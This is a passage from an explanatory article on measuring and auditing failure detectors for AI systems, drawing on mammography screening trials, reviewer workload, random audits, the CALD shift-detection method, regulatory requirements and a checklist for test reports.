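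The system tagged mammograms as normal when it found them highly unsuspicious, and raised an alert when a radiologist had cleared a mammogram that it found highly suspicious. These alerts flagged possible failures by the radiologist. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts they saw. Only follow-up of the women could show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

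Radiologists could still read the mammograms tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them, about one in 7,700. If the software had cleared these women without a radiologist, all 20 cancers would have been silent failures. The true number of cancers may be higher, because the radiologists knew about the tag and spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Even so, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if the software had cleared every tagged mammogram without a radiologist, the cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

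MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial, tested an AI system that sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% less reading with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the difference in cancers found was not statistically significant at an earlier stage of the trial, after 80,033 women.

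In MASAI, at least one radiologist was still meant to read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it did not test what happens when nobody reads the accepted cases.

### Workload and alarm fatigue

A stricter threshold catches more failures but also gives reviewers more work, which may make them less careful. Suppose the hospital raises detector A's detection rate to 90%, which also raises its false alarm rate to 20%. Radiologists now receive 2,350 flagged X-rays instead of 1,000. If the extra work lowers their correction rate from 80% to 70%, they correct 315 failures, five fewer than before. If they still introduce errors into 5% of the correct reports flagged, wrong reports rise from 210 to 280. With perfect reviewers, the same change would have cut wrong reports from 100 to 50.

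The number of flags can understate the work of reviewing them. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with an alert, more than three times as long as on those with no tag or alert. If each flagged X-ray took three times as long as an average one, reviewing detector A's 1,000 flags would take 30% as long as reading all 10,000 X-rays. A trial can measure review time directly. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed each mammogram that the AI system had flagged but the usual readers had cleared, and a team member timed them with a stopwatch.

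Flags also arrive unevenly. A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would normally get about 50 flags from detector A, but a faulty scanner could cause hundreds in one morning. The hospital needs a plan for such days, for example delaying reports, because hurried review is unreliable.

*Alarm fatigue* means that people respond less carefully after many false alarms. In the related *prevalence effect*, people miss more targets when targets make up 10% or less of the images they search. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this effect from simulated airport screening with trained staff and from real mammography. Failures make up 40% of the X-rays that detector A flags, but they would make up only about 11% if the model were wrong on just 1% of cases. Reviewers may therefore find it harder to notice the remaining failures of a better model.

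Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each sort 150 galaxy images that an AI system had deferred into two types. When one type dominated, people became less accurate on that type, possibly because a long run of the same answer made them doubt it. The prevalence effect would instead have caused more mistakes on the rare type.

The mix of cases that a detector sends to reviewers can thus change how well they work. The researchers also found that deferral by softmax score, set to send reviewers 10% of chest X-rays, sent them 48% of those with a pneumothorax (air around the lung). About 3% of the training X-rays showed a pneumothorax. If the test X-rays had the same share, about 16% of the deferred ones would show it. Reviewers would then see a more balanced mix than in ordinary work, so the galaxy result does not necessarily apply.

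### Auditing accepted cases

Once the system is in use, reviewing flagged cases cannot reveal silent failures. Radiologists who check detector A's flags find 400 failures among 1,000 X-rays. They would find the same 400 if the model had made 2,000 mistakes and the detector had missed 1,600 of them. To tell these situations apart, the hospital needs someone to read a random sample of accepted cases.

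Suppose auditors check 900 of the 9,000 accepted X-rays and find 10 failures. The selective risk is then about 1.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 2.0%, or 54 to 183 silent failures among all 9,000. If reviewers recognized all 400 flagged failures, the detection rate is between 69% and 88%. A small audit is much less informative. If 100 wrong reports had gone out, a sample of 100 accepted X-rays would still contain no failures about a third of the time.

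The hospital could find failures faster by auditing only cases just above the threshold, but it would miss the most confident mistakes. It can sample borderline cases more heavily if it also samples the rest and weights the results accordingly. The auditor should not see the model's report, since the German radiologists' reading times suggest that people look less closely at an image already marked as normal.

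Some failures become apparent only later. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that MASAI found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

A test that leaves out later diagnoses cannot count every missed cancer, and including them can considerably change the measured detection rate. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening and found that one radiologist detected 87% of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in the British health service for 39 months and found that the first reader had detected 44% of cancers and Google's AI system 54%. The two studies'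 populations differ, and some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening.

The British study also ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect anyone's care. This trial revealed a distribution shift that required recalibrating the threshold. Hospitals can use such trials to find problems like this before they harm patients.

### Loosening review in stages

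A developer can begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and its developer plans three stages of review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

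Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. The later stages are audits, which find mistakes afterwards. To limit the harm a mistake does before an audit finds it, the developer could let the system choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments.

The number of patients limits what the early stages can establish. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, this upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A weekly sample is also slow to reveal a decline. If the error rate rose to 5% and the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, 36% of the weekly samples would contain no errors.

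### Detecting harmful shift without labels

Audits need expert labels, which are slow and expensive to get, so developers also look for warning signs in unlabelled data. The simplest sign is the share of cases that the detector flags. If detector A usually flags 10% of X-rays and suddenly flags 18%, something has changed. But if new failures come with high confidence scores, the share may stay the same.

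Another option is to test statistically whether new inputs differ from old ones. Such a test also flags harmless changes, such as a new scanner whose images the model handles well. Some newer methods therefore test how easily a model can be made to contradict its own answers, which tends to be easier on data it handles badly.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt this idea to models that make predictions from tables of data. Their method, CALD, works on batches of cases:

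1. Set aside some familiar cases with known answers, called the anchor set.
2. Take a batch of new cases and record the model's answers.
3. Briefly retrain the last part of the model with two aims: to get the anchor cases right and to change its answers on the new batch.
4. Measure the model's loss (a measure of error) on the anchor cases.
5. Repeat the procedure on many familiar batches, and raise an alarm if the loss for the new batch is unusually low.

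A low loss is the warning sign because the two aims conflict less on unfamiliar cases. The model has high confidence in its answers on familiar cases, so forcing it to change them also disturbs its answers on the anchor cases. Its confidence is lower on unfamiliar cases, so it can change those answers with little effect on the anchor cases.

If the new batch is familiar, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of familiar batches. With α = 5% and K = 99, the limit is 6%. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts, and it handled harmless shifts better.

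The proof that harmful shift lowers the loss covers only extreme shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. However, the two aims conflicted less under shift on nine of those datasets, which supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that the method will work elsewhere. The limit on false alarms requires all settings to be fixed in advance, but in the main comparison one was chosen using data known to have shifted.

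An alarm from CALD applies to a whole batch, so it doesn't show which outputs are wrong or how many. Also, no method that works without labels can detect every harmful change. If a new disease looked exactly like an old scar on an X-ray, the images and the model's scores would be the same as before, and only the correct answers would differ. A hospital should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to audit more cases, and keep auditing when there is no alarm.

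### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for monitoring and evidence of performance, but the main texts on AI set no minimum detection rate for a failure detector. Hardware has diagnostic coverage targets, and these texts contain no equivalent for AI.

**United States.** The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers of medical devices report measured performance, with confidence intervals and results for relevant groups of patients. If people use the device's output, manufacturers may also need to test how well people and the device perform together. Manufacturers that rely on monitoring after release to control a risk should include their monitoring plan in the application. These recommendations are not binding. Separate regulations do require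 manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but manufacturers cannot report a failure that nobody notices.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics behind it. People who oversee a system must be able to override it and must be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The Act does not require providers to declare a detection rate, though they could choose to. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so the date that applies depends on the amended text.

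**Aviation.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a failure detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidance asks for monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation while the system runs. The paper marks several of the underlying objectives as anticipated. Dario and colleagues add that EASA has stressed the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. As these two papers describe it, the guidance does not specify what share of failures the monitors must catch.

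A safety analysis may still require a very high detection rate. Valentin and colleagues cite a target for large aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Suppose a landing system gave a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 flight hours, and every undetected error caused a crash. To meet the target, the detector could miss at most one error in a million. It would have to catch about three million errors in a row to show this by testing alone, so the developer would also need other safeguards, such as independent instruments.

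A detector can therefore meet a monitoring requirement and still miss most failures, so a buyer who wants to know its detection rate has to ask for it.

### What a test report should contain

1. **Versions:** the exact model, detector, threshold and number format tested.
2. **Intended use:** the permitted conditions, and who or what handles flagged cases.
3. **Failure:** the definition and any cut-off, the levels of severity, who assigned the labels and how often they disagreed.
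4. **Test data:** where and when the cases were collected, how they were kept separate from the training and tuning data, and the number of cases and failures from each source.
5. **Counts:** flagged failures, silent failures, false alarms and accepted correct outputs at the planned threshold.
6. **Rates:** detection rate, false alarm rate, coverage, selective risk and silent failure rate, with 95% intervals, for each source and level of severity.
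7. **Comparison:** the same figures for the softmax score, or another simple baseline, on the same outputs.
8. **Threshold:** the data and the costs or target risk used to set it, and the assumptions behind any guarantee.
9. **Timing:** for robots and vehicles, the share of failures flagged early enough for the fallback to work, and false alarms per run.
10. **Review:** what reviewers see, their correction rate, how often they spoil correct outputs, the time per case and the number of cases they can handle in a day.
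11. **End result:** the number of wrong outputs left after review, compared with using no detector.
12. **Worst misses:** the most harmful and the most confident silent failures, with an expert's comments.
13. **Audits:** how many accepted cases someone will check, how often, without seeing what, and which result would stop the system.
14. **Shift:** which signals the operator will watch, how often they give false alarms and who responds.
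15. **Retesting:** the changes that require a new test, such as a model update, a new scanner or a new group of patients.
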